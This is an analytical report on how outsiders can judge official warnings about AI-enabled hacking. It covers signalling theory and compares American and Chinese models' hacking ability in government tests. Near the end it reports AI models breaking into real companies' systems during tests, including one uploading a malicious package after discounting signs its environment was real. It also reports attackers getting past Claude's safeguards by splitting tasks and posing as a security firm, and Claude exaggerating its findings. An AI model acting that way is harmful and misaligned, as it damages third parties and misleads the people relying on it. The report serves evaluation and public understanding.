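This is the most that the agency can convey. Jain and Roy (2026) give the general thresholds in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. Three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083, and two only if it is below 1/4. With a bias of *b*, the agency switches to "high" at ½ − 2*b*. This point falls to zero when *b* is 0.25, so the agency would say "high" whatever it knew and the public would learn nothing. With a bias of 0.1, the public's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with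 0.083 if the agency had stayed silent.

The public learns little when the agency says "high", because the agency uses that word for any danger from 0.3 to 1. The public learns more from "low", which the agency uses only for danger between 0 and 0.3.

Jain and Roy also point out that communication can always fail completely. If the public ignores the agency's statements, the agency has no reason to word them carefully, and the public is then right to ignore them. Two governments that automatically dismiss each other's statements can get stuck in the same way, even when their interests are close enough for some honest communication.

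Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested the game in a laboratory. Senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', but they were more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than the theory predicts. Most such experiments let people send only numbers or similarly restricted messages, but *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that both the extra honesty and the exaggeration persist when people write in ordinary language.

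The model's biggest simplification, for judging a security agency, is that the public knows the size and direction of the bias.

### Costly signals

A speaker can go beyond cheap talk by sending a costly signal, which is a statement or act whose consequences would deter someone who did not believe the message. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to send one. It can sink costs by taking them on up front, for example by mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that will hurt it at home if it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

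Fearon's theory concerns threats and promises, in which a leader reveals what he is willing to do. It applies only by analogy to a warning about hackers, which is a claim about the world. An agency sinks costs if it spends its own budget replacing equipment it calls unsafe. It ties its hands if its director publishes a forecast so definite that she would have to explain herself if it proved wrong.

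The main criticism is that the people receiving a signal may not read it as the sender meant it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, give the example of the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy announced a blockade on television, which should have shown Moscow that he could not retreat without political damage at home. Historical work suggests that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics. The paper also cites a 2016 experiment by Quek, in which determined players were more likely to pay for a signal, but their opponents did not find them more credible as a result.

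Their own results give the theory more support. They gave 1,404 Americans a story about a dispute over an American military base abroad. Half read that a foreign country had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing, and the other half read that it had made no threat. Those who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the country's citizens approved of their leader. The drop was similar for a democracy (27.1 points) and a dictatorship (30.0), so at least in this audience's view, a public threat can make it harder for an authoritarian leader to back down too. We therefore can't assume that Beijing's public statements carry no political risk for it.

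In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a similar survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal worked, but politicians with different views on foreign policy found them credible to different degrees. Two readers with different politics can therefore see an agency back a warning with the same action and draw different conclusions.

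### Threat inflation

Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They sort explanations for it into four schools, which differ on whether anyone is being dishonest.

Realists think leaders exaggerate threats because states can never be sure of each other's intentions, so it is prudent to plan for the worst. Psychologists point to errors in reasoning that people do not notice, such as the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining a rival's conduct by its character and one's own by circumstances. An official who makes this error will see a rival's hacking as aggression and his own agency's as self-defence. A third school points to domestic politics, because officials have elections, budgets and careers to protect. Constructivists argue that a nation's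 identity and history shape which foreigners its people fear. Only the domestic explanation relies much on self-interest, and even there the official may believe what he says.

Writers who favour the domestic explanation often have policy goals of their own too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes military intervention, published *Alarums and Excursions*, which argues that American leaders exaggerate threats to win support for the ambitious policies that the country's power allows. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes persuasion through fear as a long bipartisan tradition in the United States, using China and climate change as examples. Climate change is dangerous whether or not politicians use it to frighten people, so an appeal to fear does not prove that a threat is exaggerated.

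The definition's weak point is that it depends on a "disinterested analysis", which there may be nobody outside the agency able to supply when the danger is secret or in the future. Realists add that several readings of a threat are usually plausible at the time, and that analysts can often tell which was extreme only in hindsight. Thrall and Cramer concede that some of their own contributors find the definition imperfect. Anyone who accuses an agency of threat inflation therefore needs their own estimate of the danger, and that estimate deserves the same scrutiny as the agency's.

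### Securitisation

In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of the Copenhagen School, set out a theory of how an ordinary political issue becomes a security issue. As *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* summarises it, an official or other speaker first presents the issue as an existential threat, which the school calls a securitising move. If the audience accepts this, the issue becomes one of security. Buzan and Wæver later wrote, in a definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), that the audience's agreement makes it possible to call for "urgent and exceptional measures".

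Applying the theory to the 2026 warnings means looking at what officials ask for. The Five Eyes agencies asked companies to install updates, which is not an exceptional measure. Copying a competitor's product is normally a commercial legal matter, but the NSA, CISA and FBI included it in a cybersecurity advisory in September, which went some way towards making it a security issue.

Critics say the Copenhagen School did not clearly define the audience. It might be the public, parliament, allied governments or company boards, and the theory gives no clear rule for deciding when any of them has accepted the claim. Nine years after the School's 1998 book, Stritzel thought scholars had only just begun to turn the idea into a full theory. Identifying a securitising move also does not show whether a warning is accurate, because officials can securitise a real danger or an imaginary one by the same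 steps.

### Six tests for outsiders

The theories suggest six tests that an outsider can apply, though all of them can mislead. As in the Bayesian example, each test involves comparing how likely the agency would be to say or do something if the danger were real with how likely it would be if the danger were not. Checkable evidence, independent agreement and forecasts that could prove wrong help mainly in judging accuracy. What the issuer gives up or risks by warning is evidence of sincerity, while timing and naming are evidence of motive. Statements against the issuer's interest help in judging both sincerity and accuracy.

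### Evidence that can be checked

A reader who can examine the evidence for a warning doesn't need to trust the agency that issued it. Readers can also learn something when an agency publishes no evidence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why buyers assume the worst about anything a salesman leaves out. The seller of the best product always shows his test results. Buyers then know that the sellers who show nothing have something less good, so the second-best seller does better by showing his results too, and so on down to the worst. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates such models, in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie, from cheap talk. By this reasoning, an agency that could publish strong evidence would do so, and one that publishes none probably has little.

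An agency's silence is not a sign of weak evidence when publishing that evidence would do harm. Intelligence agencies lose sources by revealing what they know, and describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, so even an agency with excellent evidence can be expected to stay silent. An agency can sometimes reduce the problem by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. When the agency later releases the document, anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash was published and that nobody has altered it since.

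Published evidence can also mislead, because the agency chooses what to publish. Even accurate figures may have little to do with the claim they accompany, as with the NCSC's incident counts.

### Cost to the issuer

A government that pays to act on its own warning probably believes it. The NSA's instruction to speed up the replacement of encryption on the government's own classified networks is stronger evidence of sincerity than advice to private companies, because the government must pay for the work.

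A government's willingness to lose money over a warning is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would have avoided the loss. Export controls on chips cost American companies sales, but a government that wanted to slow China's AI industry might accept that loss even if it thought the hacking danger was small. Accepting the loss shows that the government cares about something, but not necessarily the danger it warns about. A sincere warning can also be wrong, and governments have spent a great deal on dangers they had misjudged. The absence of a financial loss isn't evidence against a warning either, since weather forecasters can sincerely warn of a storm without losing any money.

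### Statements against the issuer's interest

In the cheap-talk example, an agency biased towards alarm conveyed more by saying "low" than by saying "high". People use the same reasoning when they believe a salesman who advises them not to buy. Reassuring statements, such as the NCSC's view that defenders will keep a structural advantage, are therefore the ones to look for.

The test depends on knowing which way the issuer is biased. Suppose the agency in the example wanted spending to be 0.1 lower than the danger justified, perhaps because it was using the same flaws to spy on others and did not want anyone to fix them. It would then switch from "low" to "high" at 0.7 instead of 0.3, and "high" would be the more precise word. A reader who mistook the direction of the bias would trust the wrong message. Agencies with both offensive and defensive jobs may be biased in different directions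 at different times. Officials also understate dangers to prevent panic or to hide an earlier failure, and a skilled persuader will concede a small point to be believed on a large one.

### Agreement from independent or rival sources

Six agencies signed the June statement. If each were as prone to false alarms as the one in the first Bayesian example (0.9 and 0.6), and each had reached its view independently, their six warnings would raise a reader's belief from 30 to 83 per cent. If all six were repeating one agency's finding, belief would rise only to 39 per cent, as it would after one warning. The signatories share intelligence, so the right figure is somewhere between 39 and 83 per cent, but an outsider cannot tell where.

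Agreement from a rival is more informative than agreement from an ally. Suppose one adviser wants spending 0.1 too high, another wants it 0.1 too low, and each gives the advice it would give if it were the only adviser. The first says "high" when the danger is above 0.3, and the second says it only when the danger is above 0.7. If both say "high", the reader learns much more than from two advisers who lean the same way.

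Rival governments can still agree for bad reasons. Their security ministries may both want wider powers, and each may find alarming claims about the other's technology useful. They may also agree about the general danger but disagree about who is responsible, and then their agreement doesn't help in judging an accusation. Denials deserve similar caution, because a state accused of hacking will usually deny it whether or not it is guilty.

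### Forecasts that can fail

To be testable, a forecast needs a defined event, a date and preferably a probability. The NCSC's forecasts for 2028 come closer to this than the June statement's "months, not years".

Anyone can measure exaggeration given enough forecasts. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. An agency that always says 85 per cent scores about 0.02 when the event occurs and 0.72 when it does not. If the events occur only half the time, it averages about 0.37, which is worse than if it had always said 50 per cent.

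A single result proves little, because an honest forecaster who says 85 per cent should still be wrong about one time in seven. Three failures out of three would be hard to excuse, since with unrelated events that would happen by chance only about once in three hundred tries. But agencies seldom publish enough comparable forecasts to build such a record.

A useful warning can make its own forecast wrong, for example by persuading hospitals to update their servers so that the attacks fail. An agency can also protect its record by forecasting events that are almost certain to happen, such as one criminal somewhere using a model to help write ransomware.

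### Timing and naming

An outsider can compare the dates of an agency's warnings with the dates of technical events, such as the release of a more capable model or the discovery of an attack, and political events, such as votes on export controls, summits and budget reviews. If the warnings keep appearing close to the political events and long after the technical ones, strategic positioning is more likely. It is also more likely if the agency names China on evidence that would not have led it to name another country, including an ally.

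Jain and Roy give a reason to expect an adviser's credibility to change with circumstances. In their example, a regional manager wants a bigger division than headquarters does, and wants it most when demand looks strong. A good sales forecast therefore makes her reports about local conditions less believable, even though the forecast contains no information about those conditions. A security agency's claims about a Chinese company may likewise deserve more doubt than usual in the week before a vote to ban that company.

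A warning can appear close to a political event by chance. Suppose a year contains twenty relevant political events on random dates, and a critic counts any warning within seven days of one as suspicious. A warning published on a random day would then have a 57 per cent chance of looking suspicious. Some agencies publish on a fixed annual schedule, so the timing of their warnings may be unrelated to political events. A new model can also prompt both a warning and a law, which then appear together although neither caused the other.

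An agency may also name one country rather than another because it has better evidence about that country's hackers. Leaving a name out can be just as political, for example during trade talks. Even strong evidence that officials timed a warning for advantage shows only their motive, not whether the threat is real. In the invented case of the power company, the agency waited for the vote to issue its warning, but the hackers were in the network.

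## How good are American and Chinese AI models at hacking?

In December 2026 the best American AI models were still better at hacking than any Chinese model that outsiders had tested. But Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had published a model that anyone could download. On simulated company networks, it did as well as an American model from June that Anthropic tightly controls. Researchers can test both countries' models on the same tasks, so this part of the dispute depends less than most on trusting an intelligence agency.

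### Anthropic's claims for Mythos

The argument began with claims in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which the company published on 7 April when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic added in a separate technical post that the model could also exploit such flaws when a user told it to.

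The company described a few flaws that software makers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

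Anthropic published only hashes of the details for many of the unpatched flaws. Outsiders could check the patched examples at once and the hashed ones eventually, but they could not verify the total. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

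Anthropic also wrote that these abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A company that sells AI and wants its government to protect that lead has reasons to make its model sound formidable, so the outside tests matter.

### What outsiders confirmed and disputed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tested the model the same month. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test. In the first, known as capture the flag, a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

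The second kind uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

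Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed both ranges. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to AISI figures quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

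Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered all the public evidence it could find for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds an exploit for a known flaw. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, but Epoch AI found that they had relied on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models came close to full marks.

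Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it had found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Epoch AI pointed out that Anthropic's partners may have found so many flaws because they had up to $100 million in free usage for the search.

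Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. His complaint about secrecy is fair, but it concerns finding vulnerabilities, and the outside tests of Mythos Preview's ability to exploit them support Anthropic.

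### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and the model has to build an exploit for each.

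Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, including credit for partial progress, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), an article in the *South China Morning Post*. Epoch AI describes a ranking of 16 abilities, the highest of which is full control of the target. If the government testers scored the benchmark in the same way, Kimi K3 showed about five of these abilities per task on average and the American models about twelve. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. For an attacker who wants to take over a machine, the difference in full control matters more than the difference in average scores.

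Shen calls 32.2 per cent an "overall" score, but it comes from this one benchmark. UK AISI and CAISI did use it to estimate Kimi K3's general hacking ability, but warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models, which were based on more tasks, because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited what they could run.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a cyber range that no model had completed until April. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had finished it six and seven times. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

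The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which normally block many hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between 32 and 76 per cent therefore reflects the difference in the two countries' technology. An ordinary criminal with a subscription to an American model would have a smaller advantage, because they would have to get past the safeguards first.

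*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, links Kimi K3's weak exploit scores to the allegation that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation fits the scores, but so does the simpler one that Moonshot was a few months behind.

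### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, the slightly stronger model that followed Mythos Preview in June. AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) that the Chinese model was the first with open weights to reach that level.

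*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes three new ranges that AISI had built with better security than The Last Ones. Each model made 32 attempts in all.

| Range | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A start inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine; 23 steps | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10; step 19 on average |
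| Doing Life Advanced | A start outside the network with no password; patched machines, but one website left vulnerable on purpose | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 0 of 10; reached step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | A network with no planted route in and no weakness that a security review could find | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

Three successes against two is too small a difference to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better hacker. If both models had a one-in-four chance of succeeding on each attempt, their totals after ten attempts would still differ about four times out of five. Twelve failures also don't prove that a network is safe, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of getting in on each attempt would fail all twelve more than a quarter of the time.

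Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task. AISI ran it as Moonshot had released it, without needing a jailbreak, a trick to make a model ignore its safeguards. The testers had Mythos 5's safeguards disabled, so an ordinary user would not get the same help from that model.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for the runs that fail. If failed runs cost about the same, each success would cost around $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Both amounts are far less than the cost of a human expert's time. AISI gave no cost figure for Mythos 5 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

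Mythos 5 was no longer the best American model by then. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, and Faisal reports that they did so in every run they completed.

### What Moonshot removed from training

The December result is awkward for Moonshot, which said in October that it had deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice exercises but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

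On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version trained without these restrictions scored 90.5. The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the older Kimi K3 had scored only 33 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the filtering removed only 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement.

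The likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming and persistence. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's abilities to its general skill at coding, reasoning and working through long tasks. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and gave it much more practice across hundreds of kinds of task. Such practice would make a model better at moving through a network even if none of the tasks involved one. If the base is the same, the new model may also have kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking.

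Moonshot's statement and AISI's result can both be true. The company promised not to push the frontier forward, and a model that matches one from June has not done so. Removing material from training is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, but a well-funded attacker could restore some of the missing knowledge with further training. Moonshot attached commercial obligations to the weights of the earlier Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but criminals can ignore such licence terms.

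### Why the results differ

According to newspaper headlines, Chinese models were well behind American ones in July and level with them in December. Most of the difference comes from which American models the testers used for comparison. In July, they compared Kimi K3 with the best American models available. In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an American model that was six months old.

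Scores on The Last Ones allow the July result to be expressed as a delay too. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on that range, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and 22 for Mythos Preview in April. That puts Kimi K3 three to five months behind the American models, roughly the same delay as for K3.1 Pro, which came out about four and a half months after the model it matched.

Several groups have estimated this delay directly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), which its newsletter repeated (Mantell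 and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured general ability, not hacking.

| Estimate | Date | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks, and ranges | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
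| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | About 4½ months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

Epoch AI's estimate is longer partly because it took Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, at a time when Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The estimates also cover different skills. As of June, Epoch AI's index drew mostly on tests of exploit development, the skill in which Kimi K3 had done worst. AISI's December ranges tested whether a model could find its way through a network, and AISI did not test exploit development. K3.1 Pro could therefore match Mythos 5 at navigating networks but be well behind at developing exploits. Moonshot's own scores suggest that it improved at both, but outsiders had not yet published a test of its exploit development.

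The gap in ability can also widen or narrow while the lag in months stays the same. American models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026, so a Chinese model with a five-month lag was further behind in ability in July than it would have been a year earlier. By December, the abilities gained that spring had reached the public after the usual delay.

All these estimates concern models that outsiders can use, so they are good evidence of what a criminal can download but weaker evidence for the NCSC's claim that the Chinese state is "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure. Chinese and American intelligence services may both have private models or extra training data.

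### What a cyber range leaves out

A range is easier to attack than a real network in several ways. AISI's older ranges had no defensive software, and none of the ranges in the Kimi tests had people watching the network, so a model could set off repeated alarms without anyone cutting it off. In The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life, the designers had planted a route to the target, so the model only had to find it. The new networks ran entirely on the company's own computers, while many real organisations keep much of their data with cloud providers. Martin quotes AISI as cautioning that neither Doing Life range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

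In other ways, a range is harder than a real attack. AISI limits how many tokens the model can use, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million in April. Real criminals can use more tokens, step in when the model gets stuck, or buy a stolen password.

Attackers can also choose their victims. If the hospital with the remote-access server has left a flaw unpatched and has nobody on duty at night to read the alerts, it is in a similar position to the network in the Doing Life Advanced range, which Kimi K3.1 Pro fully took over once in ten tries. At that success rate, a gang that tried ten such hospitals would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting into at least one, assuming that the attempts were independent and that the range is a fair guide to real networks.

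However, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got into Zero Energy, a simulated well-run network in which the designers had left no known weakness. Patched machines and restricted accounts kept out Kimi, the best open-weight model, which supports the advice in the Five Eyes and British warnings. That protection may not last, since OpenAI's models have already broken into the same network. AISI cites an NCSC judgement that the capability of today's best closed models "is likely to become available in open weight models in 2027".

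### Flaws found and patched

Outside the tests, the clearest sign of change is the number of reported vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to an update from the company. The huge updates that Horne described came later in the year, followed by a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people nicknamed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought that the strain on security teams that month looked like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs.

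These figures confirm that AI finds real flaws in real software, which no benchmark can establish. They do not show how much of the rise is due to better models and how much to more people searching. They also provide little evidence about Chinese models, because Anthropic's partners were using an American one.

Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by 22 May Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and that it could confirm patches for only 97, or 6 per cent. Schneier found this low patch rate "weird", but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who had at most a few weeks to check so many reports and repair the flaws. Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

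Slow repairs make the lag more dangerous. If open-weight models reach today's American level in four to seven months, anyone may be able to find a flaw by the summer that only the best American model can find today. Attackers also don't always need to find the flaw themselves. In a controlled experiment reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Unlike tests on a cyber range, this experiment targeted current software that millions of people use.

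### Tests that reached real companies

Some evidence about real networks came from accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

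Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that the models had discounted signs that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

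These cases partly answer the objection that ranges are artificial, because the models broke into victims' networks that nobody had built for that purpose. But the companies that reported these successes did not say how many other systems the models had tried and failed to enter, so we can't work out a success rate. The cases also don't show that a model could break into a network whose owners were watching closely. They involve American developers, and a comparison with China would require Chinese developers to disclose their accidents as fully.

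### Do the testers have an interest in the result?

Neither government tester is neutral between the United States and China. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs export controls on chips. AISI belongs to the same government as the NCSC, and it relies on American companies for early access to models and for versions without safeguards.

CAISI's earlier work shows an interest in the competition between countries. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a previous Moonshot model, measured how heavily the model censored its answers in Chinese and how few people had downloaded it, neither of which affects the security of a hospital's server. But the report also included a result unfavourable to the United States. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on one hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 42.2.

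It is hard to say which result a biased tester would want, because either one would suit some people in both Washington and Beijing. If Chinese models lag, American officials can argue that the chip controls are working and should stay. Chip makers can reply that China is too far behind to be a great threat, and Beijing can say that the warnings are exaggerated. Shen's article presented the July result in this way, as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. If Chinese models have caught up, officials can call for tighter controls, action against distillation or limits on open weights, while critics can say that the controls have failed.

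Within five months, the testers published some results that showed Chinese models close to American ones and others that showed them far behind. On 8 July CAISI reported that a Chinese open-weight model had matched an American one from February, and on 23 July it reported that Kimi K3 was far behind. An agency determined either to frighten or to reassure the public about China would have had little reason to publish both.

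Bias could still enter through smaller choices, such as which American model to compare against or which result to headline. AISI could have led its December announcement with the finding that neither model could break into a network without known weaknesses. In July it admitted that it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to maximize their performance.

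Outsiders can check some of this work. ExploitBench and Kimi K3's weights are public, so a laboratory in any country could repeat the main July test if it had enough computers. Repeating the December test would require access to AISI's ranges. The best available check on the December result is an estimate by Epoch AI, which is not a government body. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is a little longer than AISI's, but it also finds that the best open-weight models reach the American frontier's hacking ability in months.

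## Have attackers used AI, and has the damage grown?

Attackers use AI, and in several recorded cases they have used it to break into real networks. There is less evidence that AI makes them more successful, and most of that evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security services. The published figures do not show that AI has raised the total harm from hacking.

A single well-documented break-in can prove that attackers use AI, but showing that AI makes them more successful requires a definition of success and a comparison with similar attackers who work without it. Suppose a gang tries to break into 20 networks a month and gets into four. With AI agents, it tries 200 and gets into 20. Its success rate has halved, but it has five times as many victims. Total harm still might not have risen, because the gang might have taken victims that other gangs would have attacked, or victims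 might have become better at restoring their systems from backups.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

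The hackers connected Claude to ordinary open-source security tools and chose the targets themselves. They got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped a target's network, found a flaw and wrote an exploit. After a person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

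In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At those ratios, one person could in principle supervise about twenty such jobs at once. If the figures are right, the group mainly gained labour from Claude, since most of the group's tools were free and familiar.

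Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The percentage measures the share of work done by AI, not how much the attack depended on it. Scanning software may also send nearly all the traffic in an attack without AI, but the people using it are still considered the attackers.

Claude also exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. In the summary it published alongside the report, Anthropic at first gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

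The company had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not explain why in either document. It also did not name any victims or publish indicators of compromise (server addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces), which other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders.

Security researchers objected at once. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the complete lack of indicators and thought that existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools anyway. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. (Meta had released many open-weight models, so he had an interest too.)

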